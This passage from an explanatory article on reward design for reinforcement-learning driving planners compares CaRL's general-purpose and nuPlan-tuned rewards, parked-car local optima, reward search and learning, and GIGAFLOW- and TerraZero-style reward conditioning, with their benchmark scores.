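| Progress earns nothing | on sidewalks and in oncoming lanes | anywhere off the route's road sections |
| Braking limit | 20 m/s² | 4.05 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration limit | 9 m/s² | 4.89 m/s² |
| Jerk limit | 30 m/s³ | 8.37 m/s³ |
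| Survival bonus | none | 60 of 100 points |

Jaeger and colleagues dropped the rules on red lights and stop signs, which nuPlan's score doesn't count either. They also dropped the rules on straying and standing still, because a 15-second scene offers no obvious threshold for them. The extra half metre of freedom lets the car leave the middle of the lane when it needs to move over for vehicles parked at the roadside.

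Jaeger and colleagues also set different comfort limits for CARLA and nuPlan. Nobody has measured what feels comfortable in CARLA's simulated cars, so they chose loose limits there that the policy could easily stay within. The braking limit of 20 m/s² is about twice the acceleration of gravity, far beyond any comfortable stop. For nuPlan, they took the limits from the benchmark's comfort term, which Motional had derived from human driving.

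The survival bonus gives the car a reason to stay safe after it has finished its route. The new reward is

r\* = (1 − s) × r + 100s / N,

where s is the share of the total that comes from surviving and N is the number of steps. With s = 0.6 and N = 150, each step earns 0.4 times the original reward plus a constant 0.4. The maximum is still 100, of which 40 points come from progress.

A car that finishes its route after 12 seconds and immediately crashes gets 99 points under the original reward, only one less than a car that stays safe. With the bonus, it gets 39.6 points for the route, after the deduction for the crash, and 48 for surviving 120 steps. Its total is 87.6, which is 12.4 below the maximum.

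The bonus also changes how the reward ranks driving against parking. In CARLA, a car that crashes halfway earns 49 points and a parked car earns 0. Knox and colleagues regard this ranking as a fault. In nuPlan, a parked car earns 60 if nothing hits it, and a car that crashes halfway through the scene and the route earns 49.6. Driving therefore earns more on average than parking only if it succeeds more than about 21% of the time. Most people would prefer this ranking, but it takes the reward further from nuPlan's metric, which gives both cars 0. The bonus also brings back some reward for standing still, the feature that made Roach's reward exploitable.

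Despite this, the policy learned to drive. After 500 million steps, CaRL had the highest scores of all the purely learned planners that Jaeger and colleagues compared on Val14:

| Planner | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.6 | 76.1 |

CaRL's score drops by less than a point between the two kinds of traffic, while Diffusion Planner's drops by 6.9 and PlanTF's by 8.5. This may be due to CaRL's training data rather than its reward, since CaRL trained in both kinds of traffic, with an equal chance of each in every scene, while the imitation planners learned only from recordings. CaRL is also faster than PDM-Closed, taking 14 milliseconds per decision instead of 104, because its network is small.

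Comfort was CaRL's weakest term in both modes, at about 89. In non-reactive traffic, this accounts for roughly 1.4 of the 8.7 points CaRL fell short of a perfect score. The formulas suggest that this may be because the reward can penalize discomfort less than the metric does. If a car exceeds one comfort limit at the start of a scene, the metric deducts 12.5 points, but the reward loses at most 3.3, one twelfth of the 40 points for progress. Jaeger and colleagues later matched such trade-offs to the metric in their nuPlan-tuned version.

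The two versions share a basic form. Both measure success by route progress, reduce it with multiplicative penalties and end the episode after a serious fault, and neither copies nuPlan's weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2. But the list of serious faults and the comfort limits follow the benchmark closely, and the survival share of 0.6 is a new number that someone had to choose. The reward is general in that a designer can keep its structure, but the designer still has to fill in local rules. Jaeger and colleagues trained a separate policy for each simulator, so the results don't show that a policy trained in one can drive in the other.

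### Later systems with similar rewards

An independent group has since used the CARLA version for a very different kind of policy. In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) started from a model built on a large vision-language network that had learned by imitation to drive from camera images. They kept the large network fixed and used PPO with CaRL's reward to train a small correction to the model's proposed path and speed.

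On longest6 v2, this raised the Driving Score from 18.4 to 39.9 and route completion from 21% to 47%. The result isn't comparable with CaRL's 64, because CaRL receives the true positions of all road users. The effect of scale was again large:

| Training | Steps | Mini-batch | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | – | 18.4 |
| With CaRL's reward | 10 million | 256 | 12.7 |
| With CaRL's reward | 40 million | 1,024 | 25.3 |
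| With CaRL's reward | 100 million | 4,096 | 39.9 |

The smallest run made the model worse than it was after imitation. This agrees with CaRL's finding that the simple reward does poorly with small mini-batches, although Shi and colleagues varied data and mini-batch size together.

On Bench2Drive's short routes, where imitation already worked well, the Driving Score rose only slightly, from 85.1 for SimLingo, an imitation model of the same kind, to 85.9 for the version of CLEAR with the same backbone. Bench2Drive's separate comfort measure fell from 33.7 to 31.1, which would be unsurprising if CLEAR's comfort limits were as loose as CaRL's in CARLA. Shi and colleagues trained CLEAR only with CaRL's reward, so their results show that this reward works for a camera-based model, but not that it works better than the alternatives. They also note that it suits a metric with a clear best result,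 and leave open how to design a reward for a metric that has none.

Other recent designs borrow parts of the idea but subtract some penalties again. *CRAFT* (2026) bases its two rewards on CaRL's terms for progress, staying on the route and safety. It uses a multiplier for poor lane position and heading, but subtracts separate penalties for faults such as driving in the opposite lane. Its collision penalty grows with the speed of impact, as Roach's did.

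*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) trains on stretches of 3.2 seconds. Its reward formula is close to CaRL's and multiplies progress by factors for lane position, direction, speed, time to collision and comfort. None of these factors can fall below 0.1, so a car that drives badly still gains something from moving forward. Near-critical faults bring a further deduction, and a collision or a clear departure from the road replaces the whole stretch's return with −5. This penalty is much harsher than CaRL's single point, but ending such a short stretch early would be a weak punishment on its own because the car has little future progress to lose.

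## Tuning the same reward to nuPlan's score

CaRL's general-purpose reward and nuPlan's closed-loop score (CLS) define a perfect drive in largely the same way, but they deduct different amounts for each fault. No planner drives perfectly in all 1,118 scenes of Val14, so these amounts influence which imperfect policy results from training. Jaeger and colleagues therefore trained a second nuPlan model whose reward copies the score's trade-offs.

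### From a product to a sum

In the general-purpose reward, speeding, discomfort and a short time to collision each reduce the credit for progress by a factor. The tuned reward instead gives separate credit for complying with each of these three rules and adds it to the credit for progress. It weights the terms in the same ratio as nuPlan's score, with 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision, 4 for the speed limit and 2 for comfort.

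The CaRL paper describes this change in words and gives no formula. The simplest one that fits the description, for a scene of N = 150 steps, is

r = [ 5·RC + (100/N) × (5·TTC + 4·SC + 2·C) ] / 16.

RC is the percentage of the route the car covered in that step. TTC, SC and C range from 0 to 1 and indicate whether the car follows the rules on time to collision, speed and comfort. A faultless scene earns 100 points, 31.25 from progress and 68.75 from the other three terms.

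The new formula changes what each fault costs. In this comparison, every fault lasts for the whole scene, and a perfect drive is worth 100 points under all three formulas:

| Fault | CLS | General-purpose reward | Summed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding one comfort limit | 12.5 | 3.3 | 12.5 |
| Short time to collision | 31.3 | 20 | 31.3 |
| Driving 8 km/h over the limit | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| Covering 10% less distance | 3.1 | 4 | 3.1 |

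The summed reward matches the metric exactly only for faults that begin in the first step. If the car brakes too hard two thirds of the way through the scene, the metric still deducts 12.5 points, but the summed reward deducts about 4, assuming the car loses the comfort credit from then until the end.

The paper also doesn't say whether the tuned reward keeps the survival bonus or includes anything like the metric's minimum-progress multiplier. Both would affect how much reward a parked car can earn.

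### Where the points came from

The tuned model scored 93.87 in non-reactive traffic, up from 91.25, and 93.12 in reactive traffic, up from 90.60. It was the first purely learned planner to beat the rule-based PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. (GIGAFLOW, a learned planner from about the same time, also beat it, but has a published score only for reactive traffic.) In non-reactive traffic, the terms of the score were:

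| Term | General-purpose | Tuned | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collisions (multiplier) | 97.36 | 97.23 | 98.12 |
| Drivable area (multiplier) | 99.28 | 100.00 | 99.64 |
| Driving direction (multiplier) | 99.02 | 99.78 | 99.96 |
| Minimum progress (multiplier) | 99.37 | 99.55 | 99.11 |
| Time to collision (weight 5) | 92.04 | 93.47 | 93.29 |
| Progress (weight 5) | 94.44 | 96.14 | 92.14 |
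| Speed limit (weight 4) | 98.74 | 98.41 | 99.83 |
| Comfort (weight 2) | 89.09 | 97.14 | 95.08 |
| **CLS** | **91.25** | **93.87** | **92.84** |

Comfort changed the most. Each scene either passes or fails this test, so the number of failures can be calculated from the average scores. Of the 1,118 scenes, 122 failed under the general-purpose reward and 32 under the tuned one. In reactive traffic, failures fell from 128 to 33.

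Three of the four weighted terms moved as the new penalties suggest. The reward now penalizes discomfort and a short time to collision more, and both became rarer. It penalizes speeding less, and compliance with the limit fell slightly in both kinds of traffic. The fourth term, progress, rose even though the penalty for falling short is now smaller. The lighter penalty for speeding may have helped the car get further, and so may the additional training data.

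Tuning barely changed collision avoidance. Collisions caused the equivalent of 29.5 failed scenes in non-reactive traffic before tuning and 31 after, with hitting an object such as a traffic cone counted as half a failure. In reactive traffic, the number fell from 33 to 32.5. PDM-Closed had only 21 in non-reactive traffic and 23.5 in reactive traffic. The tuned model overtook PDM-Closed despite causing more collisions, mainly because it covered more of the human's distance. Four more points of progress add 1.25 points to CLS.

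A higher comfort term also doesn't necessarily mean a smoother ride. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares Plan-R1, another nuPlan planner, before and after reinforcement learning. Its CLS rose by 3.4 points in non-reactive traffic and 6.7 in reactive traffic, and its average peak jerk rose by 0.07 and 0.15 m/s³ respectively. These jerk increases are small next to the comfort limit of 8.37 m/s³. The comfort term showed no clear change in non-reactive traffic and fell by only 0.9 points in reactive traffic. CaRL's comfort figures likewise count how often the car stayed within the limits, not how close to them it drove, and the CaRL paper doesn't report peak jerk.

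### Why the terms don't multiply to the total

Comfort rose by 8.05 points and has a weight of 2 out of 16, so it added 8.05 × 2/16 = 1.01 points to the weighted average. Progress added 0.53 and time to collision 0.45, while the speed limit subtracted 0.08. Together these changes raised the weighted average from 94.10 to 96.00. The product of the four average multipliers rose from 0.951 to 0.966, mostly because the car stopped leaving the drivable area and drove against traffic less often.

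Multiplying these averages gives only a rough estimate of the score:

| | General-purpose | Tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average × multipliers | 94.10 × 0.951 = 89.5 | 96.00 × 0.966 = 92.7 | 3.2 |
| Published CLS | 91.25 | 93.87 | 2.6 |

The estimates are too low because nuPlan, like NAVSIM, multiplies the terms within each scene before averaging. If M is a scene's combined multiplier and W is its weighted average, then

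average of (M × W) = average of M × average of W + covariance of M and W.

The covariance is positive when the policy does badly on both in the same scenes, which is common in driving. A car that causes a collision was usually too close to the other road user just before, so it also fails the time-to-collision test. The collision already brings that scene's score to zero, so the second failure lowers the time-to-collision average but not the score. If 30 of the general-purpose model's 89 time-to-collision failures happened in scenes with a score of zero, they would account for 0.8 points of the estimate's 1.8-point shortfall.

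The shortfall is smaller for the tuned model, at 1.2 points, so the estimate exaggerates the gain. The published averages are therefore not enough to divide the 2.6 points exactly among the terms, but they suggest that comfort contributed the most, roughly one point. The pattern is similar in reactive traffic, where comfort added 1.06 points to the weighted average and progress added 0.71.

### What else changed between the two runs

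Jaeger and colleagues changed the training as well as the reward to get the highest score they could. They trained the tuned model for 1 billion steps instead of 500 million. They doubled the number of parallel simulators from 512 to 1,024 and the mini-batch from 4,096 to 8,192 steps.

The data and the mini-batch grew by the same factor, so the number of adjustments to the network stayed the same. Each run had about 30,500 rounds of data collection with 16 adjustments per round, or roughly 488,000 adjustments in total. In the tuned run, each adjustment was averaged across twice as much driving. The extra steps came from the same 269,075 training scenes. If every scene ran for its full 15 seconds, 500 million steps would cover the training set about 12 times and a billion about 25 times.

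The paper does not report the two runs that would have separated the causes, one with the general-purpose reward and the larger training budget, and the other with the tuned reward and the smaller budget. It also does not report how much nuPlan scores vary between training runs. Each pass-or-fail term in its results corresponds to a whole number of scenes out of 1,118, which suggests that each row describes one trained policy rather than an average over several. A second run with the same reward might have scored somewhat higher or lower.

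The individual terms offer some clues about the cause. The summed reward raised the penalty for one comfort violation almost fourfold, and comfort then improved far more than any other term, so the reward very likely contributed. But two terms that aren't in the 5:5:4:2 ratio also improved. The number of scenes in which the car left the drivable area fell from 8 to 0 in non-reactive traffic, and driving direction improved in both kinds of traffic. The multipliers account for about 1.4 of the 3.2 points in the rough estimate. More data and steadier adjustments may explain much of that, though a change in reward can also affect behaviour it doesn't cover.

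Testing the weights separately is feasible. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests different reward weights on a set of difficult scenes, using a nuPlan planner that combines planning with predictions of what other road users will do. Changing the weights made little difference, while removing whole terms, especially progress, lowered performance noticeably. In a second benchmark with more interaction between vehicles, removing the collision terms lowered performance more. Because this is a different kind of planner, the result doesn't show that CaRL's weights were unimportant, but it does show that a better score after reweighting shouldn't be credited to the weights without a test.

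### What a parked car can earn

The main disadvantage of the summed reward is that it pays a car for standing still. A parked car never exceeds the speed limit and never brakes or turns too sharply. Unless another road user approaches it on a collision course, it also passes the time-to-collision test. It misses only the credit for progress, so it can collect

(5 + 4 + 2) / 16 = 11/16,

or 68.75 of the 100 points. The metric has the same weights but gives this car 0, because its minimum-progress multiplier cancels everything else. A reward that copies the weights without that multiplier therefore values parking very differently from the metric.

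Parking is not the best policy under the summed reward, since a faultless drive earns 100. It is a local optimum that can trap a policy that doesn't yet drive well. Suppose that a successful trip earns the full 100 points and a failed one ends in a collision halfway through the scene and the route. The success rate at which driving becomes better than parking then depends heavily on the reward:

| Reward | Return of a parked car | Success rate needed |
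|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, CARLA | 0 | none |
| General-purpose, nuPlan | 60 | 21% |
| Summed, without survival bonus | 68.75 | 39% |
| Summed, with survival bonus | 87.5 | 75% |

The last row assumes that the survival bonus still makes up 60% of the total. A parked car would then receive all 60 of those points and 11/16 of the remaining 40.

Besides risking a collision, an untrained policy is likely to exceed a comfort limit as soon as it moves. If that forfeits the comfort credit for the rest of the scene, the car loses 12.5 points, as much as it would earn for covering 40% of the route. If the time to collision is short at the start, the car loses as many points as it would earn for covering the entire route. The first attempts at driving would therefore usually lower the return, and training would make the policy less likely to drive.

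The general-purpose reward for CARLA avoids this by multiplying progress by comfort. A metre driven clumsily still earns some reward, but a parked car earns none, even though it is perfectly comfortable, because it makes no progress.

The metric's weights could also be combined with a product. For example, each step could earn

r = RC × (5 + 5·TTC + 4·SC + 2·C) / 16.

Under this formula, a parked car gets 0, a faultless drive gets 100, and a comfort violation lasting the whole drive still takes off 12.5 points. The disadvantage is that a car covering 10% less distance would lose 10 points instead of the metric's 3.1. The formula would also need a survival bonus or something similar for cars that finish early. The CaRL paper doesn't report a test of such a version, so we don't know whether it would match the tuned model's scores.

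*Plan-R1* (2025) keeps a different part of the metric's structure. Its reward multiplies a weighted sum by pass-or-fail safety checks, with a weight of 5 for time to collision, as in CLS, but only 2 for the speed limit. A parked car that nothing hits would pass a collision check and could still earn credit for comfort and for keeping to the speed limit. However, Plan-R1's reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained to drive by imitation, so the policy is much less likely to learn to stay parked.

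### Why nuPlan training escapes the trap

CaRL had no imitation stage, but the tuned model still learned to drive, and it failed the minimum-progress test in only 5 of the 1,118 non-reactive scenes. Jaeger and colleagues give two reasons why parking was less of a problem in nuPlan.

The first is that the car starts at the recorded human's speed, so it is already moving whatever the policy does. CaRL's outputs in nuPlan range from braking at 3.2 m/s² to accelerating at 2.4 m/s². If the human was driving at 10 m/s, the car needs about three seconds and 16 metres to stop, even at full braking. If an untrained policy's random outputs averaged to the middle of the range, which is braking at 0.4 m/s², the car would cover 105 metres of clear, straight road in 15 seconds and still be moving. The policy therefore earns credit for progress before it has learned anything, and training can reinforce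 whatever keeps the car on the road for longer.

The second reason, which is less straightforward, is that replayed traffic can run into a stationary car. In the general-purpose nuPlan reward, a collision doesn't end the episode if CaRL's car is stationary, because some collisions with replayed traffic are unavoidable. If the tuned reward kept this exception, hitting a parked car wouldn't end the episode. But the time-to-collision check predicts the movement of every road user, and the paper mentions no exception there for a stationary car. A parked car would then lose its time-to-collision credit when a vehicle approached from behind, leaving it with at most 6/16 of the reward from that point on. The episode would also end if another vehicle hit the car while it was still slowing down.

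This second reason also applies mainly to the half of CaRL's nuPlan episodes with replayed traffic, because reactive vehicles brake for a stationary car. The moving start helps in both kinds of traffic and is probably the more important reason, but the paper doesn't test the two separately. Starting every scene with the car at rest would separate them.

### The reported failure in CARLA

Neither form of help is available in CARLA, because the car starts at rest and the background traffic isn't a recording that continues whatever the car does. An untrained policy would have to discover by itself that moving is worthwhile, while the summed reward already gives it credit for staying still.

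A rough calculation shows how difficult this could be. Suppose the summed reward gives up to one point per step in CARLA, in the same 5:5:4:2 ratio. With CaRL's discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a car that stands still for the permitted 90 seconds has a discounted return of about 69. A car that drives perfectly at full speed must last 11.6 seconds before crashing to match that return. Under CaRL's general-purpose reward, about ten metres of driving is enough to match standing still.

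The ratio also doesn't fully specify a reward for CARLA. Every nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds, so a second of comfort has a fixed value relative to the whole route. CARLA's drives have no fixed duration, so a slower car collects more points if each second of comfortable driving earns a fixed number. Someone has to decide how many metres of progress a second of comfort is worth.

Jaeger and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, training with the summed reward made performance in CARLA worse, and they attribute this to the parked-car problem. They published no numbers for these experiments, so the Driving Score, number of runs, mini-batch size and length of training are unknown. They also don't explain how they adapted the reward to CARLA's longer drives. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the policy stopped driving altogether or just drove somewhat worse, or whether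 more training would have solved the problem.

Their explanation is plausible because a policy trained on Roach's reward, which is also a sum, stood still on many CARLA routes when the mini-batch was larger. But that reward gave a stationary car credit for its position and heading, and its weights were different. The result therefore shows that a summed reward can trap a policy in CARLA, but it doesn't show how badly this particular reward does so.

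Jaeger and colleagues advise against the summed reward in general, but consider it useful for maximizing the nuPlan score. In line with this advice, the abstract of their published paper gives the general-purpose model's scores, and the tuned model's higher scores appear only in the appendix.

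## Setting reward weights by search, by learning or at test time

To fit CaRL's reward to nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues copied the weights in the benchmark's formula. The benchmark uses those weights to rank finished drives, and they may not be the best ones for training a policy that can't drive yet. Researchers can instead use measured results to choose the weights. An outer-loop search trains a separate policy for each candidate reward and keeps the reward whose policy scores best. Reward learning fits the reward to the scores of recorded drives while the policy trains. Reward conditioning trains one policy under many different weights, so researchers can choose the weights after training.

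### Searching for a reward

An outer-loop search trains a policy on each candidate reward in an ordinary training run, scores that policy on the benchmark and then proposes new candidates. The search uses only the final scores, so the metric can contain any number of pass-or-fail terms.

The simplest outer loop draws every candidate at random. Evolutionary methods use the scores of earlier candidates to choose new ones. For example, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a group of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over all the weights. It then shifts the distribution towards the candidates that scored well and stretches it in the directions that helped. Genetic programming recombines and alters pieces of formulas, so it can change a reward's terms as well as its weights.

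Language models can write a reward as program code. The model proposes several versions, each version is used to train a policy, and the model revises the code based on the results. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) reports that Ma and colleagues combined language models with evolutionary search in this way and got rewards that beat expert-written ones on most of their tasks. Rewriting the code can fix faults that reweighting can't. Changing the weights can't stop the summed nuPlan reward from rewarding a parked car unless every term except progress is dropped, but new code could add the missing minimum-progress multiplier.

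Metoyer's own experiment compared CMA-ES with random search on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which an agent finds keys, opens doors and fetches objects. PPO trained on each task's own reward plus a bonus for four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and toggling a door or box. Each event relieves a "need" h, which starts every episode at 0.5 and may refill over time. The bonus at each step is the fall in

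V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄².

The search set twelve numbers: a weight, an amount of relief and a refill rate for each need. The bonuses over an episode add up to the first value of V minus the last. For the reward that CMA-ES selected, this total could not exceed 0.64.

Each method tried 120 rewards, with three training runs on each of two tasks. Metoyer then retrained the three best rewards from each method with ten new random seeds per task. Altogether this took 1,560 training runs and about 3.1 billion steps, three times as many as CaRL's tuned nuPlan run, for tasks far simpler than driving. The scores below are success rates averaged over the whole of training and over both tasks:

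| Method | Best three in the search | Same three with new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.71, 0.69, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.60, 0.50 |
| Random search | 0.61, 0.58, 0.51 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.62 |

CMA-ES's lead disappeared on retesting. Metoyer suggests a winner's curse, in which the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. That would explain why the CMA-ES rewards scored lower on retesting, but not why the random ones scored higher. In the final tests on the two training tasks, the reward selected by CMA-ES did not significantly beat the one selected by random search. Testing one selected reward per method is not enough to rank the methods themselves.

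Metoyer had publicly registered the later tests before the search began. One test used a task that was not part of the search, in which the agent must find a key to a locked room. The CMA-ES reward did better on this task than the task reward alone, and better than a standard novelty bonus or the reward from random search. But the agent learned to solve the task in only 4 of 20 training runs with the CMA-ES reward, compared with all 20 using a hand-designed reward with events specific to the key and the locked door.

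The other test added a shortcut, a free action that sets every need to zero and so gives the agent the whole remaining bonus. Metoyer retrained the agent from scratch on one of the original tasks, with and without this action. The average success rate over training was 0.83 without it and 0.14 with it, lower than with the task reward alone. The formula suggests that this happened because using the shortcut at the first step immediately earns 0.64, the most the bonus can ever total. In the selected reward, only the need for new views refills, so picking up the key or opening the door earns no bonus for the rest of the episode. In an earlier study, Metoyer had seen agents stop solving the task for a similar shortcut even though solving it was still the best policy under their reward.

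A search can rule out a reward only for faults that show up in the environments it uses. For example, a search on nuPlan might select a reward that gives high scores for standing still, a weakness that would appear only in CARLA.

Training time is the other difficulty. CaRL's final CARLA run took a week, so 120 such runs would occupy the same server for more than two years. Shorter runs are feasible but can favour the wrong reward. Roach's reward beat CaRL's with small mini-batches, but only CaRL's still worked with larger ones.

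Noise between training runs also inflates the winner's score. Policies trained on CaRL's reward with mini-batches of 1,024 scored 38 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 between runs. If 120 candidate rewards all had that average and spread, and each had a single run, the best would score about 46 by luck. A search therefore needs fresh runs to confirm its winner, as in Metoyer's study.

### Learning a reward from the score

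*Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023) presents LR4GPM, a method that avoids a full training run for every candidate reward by adjusting the reward while the policy trains. It also handles metrics that combine averages over many drives and so can't score each drive separately.

Their main example is a driving competition held at a 2020 conference on distributed artificial intelligence (DAI). The default reward from the organisers led to poor scores, so many entrants put a lot of work into designing their own. In the scenario that Qian and colleagues used, the metric was

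0.4 · A · (1 − B/B_max) + 0.1 · (1 − C/W) + 0.5 · D/L.

A is the share of missions that the car completes without a serious infraction such as a crash. B is the average time taken, C is the average distance from the lane centre, and D is the average distance driven along the route. The other letters are the maximum time, half the width of the road and the length of the route.

In the first term, the value of saving time depends on safety across the whole set of missions. If every mission succeeds, cutting the average time by a tenth of the maximum adds 0.04 to the score. If only half succeed, the same saving adds 0.02. No fixed reward per second is right in both cases, just as no fixed reward per picture could reproduce Panoptic Quality.

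LR4GPM's reward is a neural network that can output several numbers at each step instead of one. The method adds up each number over a drive and averages the totals over a set of drives, 20 in the driving experiment. A polynomial then turns these averages into an estimate of the metric. Training adjusts the network and the polynomial to reduce

(true metric for the set − estimated metric for the set)².

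PPO then improves the policy's estimated metric while the reward stays fixed. The method refits the reward on drives from the new policy, and the two phases alternate. Because a polynomial can multiply its inputs, one output could come to track safety and another could come to track time, and their product could reproduce the first term of the competition's metric.

In the driving experiment, LR4GPM did better than a version that learned a single reward per step. Qian and colleagues explain that a sum of rewards can't express this metric. That is true of the metric as a whole, but a smooth formula is nearly linear close to any one policy, so a single reward could approximate it if the method refits that reward often. The single-reward version may also have done worse because it was harder to fit or adapted too slowly as the policy changed.

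LR4GPM also beat PPO trained with the rewards that the competition's winner and runner-up had designed. Qian and colleagues report this result only as learning curves averaged over 20 training runs per method, and give no numerical final scores. The test covered one loop-shaped road with one controlled car, and it compared the entrants' rewards, not their complete entries.

The method includes three additions, and removing any of them lowered the driving score. Since a changing reward can destabilise the policy, PPO trains on a blend of the current reward network and an older copy. When fitting the reward, the method draws 84 sets of drives and discards the 20 with the lowest scores, so that its estimate is most accurate for good driving. Each training round ends with a small search, in which the method tries 16 different updates of the policy, scores each on the true metric and keeps the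 best.

On four simulated robot tasks where the metric was an ordinary sum of rewards, LR4GPM nearly matched PPO on three and beat it on the fourth. PPO had the advantage of receiving the true reward at every step, while LR4GPM had to infer it from the totals. The fourth task had sparse rewards, so a learned reward may help most when the original gives little guidance.

nuPlan's closed-loop score is already an average over scenes, which one reward can match if the state records past violations. LR4GPM's several outputs would therefore add little. Fitting the reward to whole scenes might still solve the parked-car problem. The metric gives a parked car 0, so a network that fitted such scenes well would have to give it a total near 0 too. Qian and colleagues did not test this on nuPlan. A learned reward is also hard to inspect, because the designer gets a network that changed throughout training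 and not a formula with a few weights. Checks like those of Knox and colleagues would have to rely on sample drives.

### One policy for many rewards

GIGAFLOW, a simulator and training method that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, introduced, postpones the choice of weights until after training. At the start of each episode, every simulated road user draws its own reward weights at random, and its policy receives them as input. Training maximises the average, over all these draws, of

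Σₜ γᵗ (w₁r₁,ₜ + w₂r₂,ₜ + w₃r₃,ₜ + …),

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the separate terms of the reward. The main ones are:

| Event | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | +1 |
| Collision | between 0 and 3, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed |
| Leaving the road | between 0 and 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | between 0 and 1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit | between 0 and 0.1 per step |

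An agent with a red-light weight of 0 loses no reward for driving through a red light, while one with a weight of 1 loses as much as it would gain from reaching a goal. The same network has to learn both ways of driving. It takes the weights as inputs, so changing them after training changes how the agent drives without retraining the network.

The method trains by self-play. One network controls up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world. Each has its own reward weights, which the others can't see, so cautious drivers meet aggressive ones and a few that are willing to drive against the traffic. This traffic is much more varied than traffic made up of IDM cars, which all follow one rule.

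GIGAFLOW's reward is a sum, the same form that trapped policies in CARLA, but standing still earns very little. By the published formulas, a stationary car in the middle of its lane earns at most about 0.0002 per step. Driving along the lane at more than 2.5 m/s earns a further 0.00075, and reaching a goal earns 1. The random weights may also help, because an agent with a collision weight near 0 loses little in a slow crash and so has a reason to start driving before it can do so safely. All agents share one network, so they all benefit from what this agent learns. Knox and colleagues similarly suggested starting with a small crash penalty and raising it later.

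Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained on eight CARLA maps, which they stretched, sheared and mirrored. They then tested a single policy on three benchmarks without further training:

| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier planner in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1 test routes (DS) | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes (DS) | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, original longest6 (DS) | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, Val14 in reactive traffic (CLS) | 93.8 | 92.2 |
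| Waymax (combined score) | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

The CARLA results come from older benchmarks than longest6 v2, so the 92 isn't comparable with CaRL's 64. Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made one by multiplying the ratio of the distance driven to the human's, capped at 1, by the share of scenes in which the car neither collided nor left the road. They also gave the policy the human's final position as an intermediate goal, which reveals where the human ended up but not the full path.

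It is unclear whether GIGAFLOW used the same weights on all three benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the tests "zero-shot", meaning that they did not train on the benchmarks, but they could still have given the policy different inputs for each. Their account of the tests doesn't list the weights. They mention that the weights "can be tuned" as a possible further step, to bring the policy closer to an ideal recorded driver.

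They published the weights for a separate endurance test in their own simulator. Every car in the test had a weight of 3, the top of the training range, for both collisions and leaving the road. The cars averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents. Besides changing the weights, the team removed noise from the cars' movements and let the policy decide about 15 times a second instead of three.

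They also tested which weights affect driving most by running the policy in nuPlan scenes with 200 random settings and grouping the resulting paths. The car's preferred position within its lane best explained the differences, followed by how close it had to come to a goal. Collision and red-light weights were not among the six most influential. This ranking is a poor measure of their effect on safety, because a weight can matter a great deal in rare emergencies without changing most paths.

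### A trillion steps and a billion

GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 on nuPlan, close to the 93.1 that CaRL, Jaeger and colleagues' policy, reached in reactive traffic with the tuned reward. But GIGAFLOW trained for a trillion steps, compared with CaRL's billion, and each of its steps was three times as long. Its policy therefore had about 9,500 years of driving experience, while CaRL had about three.

If only the nuPlan score matters, CaRL's approach needs far less experience than GIGAFLOW's. But the comparison doesn't show that CaRL's reward is a thousand times more efficient. The tuned CaRL policy was trained on nuPlan scenes for that benchmark alone. GIGAFLOW used no nuPlan data in training, and its larger amount of training produced a policy that also drives in CARLA and Waymax.

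Counting steps also exaggerates the difference in computing cost. GIGAFLOW simulates simplified vehicles on flat maps and collects experience from every agent at once. Its full run took about 1,900 GPU-hours, while CaRL's CARLA run of only 300 million steps took about 1,300, although the GPUs may differ in speed. At less than $5 per million kilometres, GIGAFLOW's 1.6 billion kilometres cost under $8,000. Reward conditioning on this scale depends on a very fast simulator, which is expensive to build.

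Fast simulation and random reward weights don't guarantee GIGAFLOW's results. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used a similar method and got the intended range of driving styles, but their policies scored lower than GIGAFLOW's on CARLA and Waymax.

### TerraZero and settings for each benchmark

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, July 2026), from Applied Intuition and the University of California, Berkeley, reported higher nuPlan scores with a related method. It kept GIGAFLOW's general form of reward but used real road maps from nuPlan, filled with randomly generated traffic and hazards, including construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. The policy receives 19 reward settings and four numbers that describe how the vehicle responds to its controls.

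Wu and colleagues state that they set these inputs for each benchmark, without retraining. TerraZero scored 94.19 on Val14 in reactive traffic. Their comparison lists CaRL at 90.60, its score with the general-purpose reward, but the tuned CaRL scored 93.12, about one point behind TerraZero. The difference in safety is larger than that gap suggests. TerraZero lost the equivalent of 11 failed scenes out of 1,118 to collisions, compared with about 18 for GIGAFLOW and 32.5 for the tuned CaRL.

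The second benchmark, InterPlan, uses nuPlan's score but alters the recorded scenes to create rare situations, such as an accident site or a stopped vehicle that the car has to steer around. Wu and colleagues compare TerraZero with SPDM, a rule-based planner that generates many candidate paths and chooses among them:

| Planner | Val14 | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM, 15 candidate paths | 92.28 | 42.00 |
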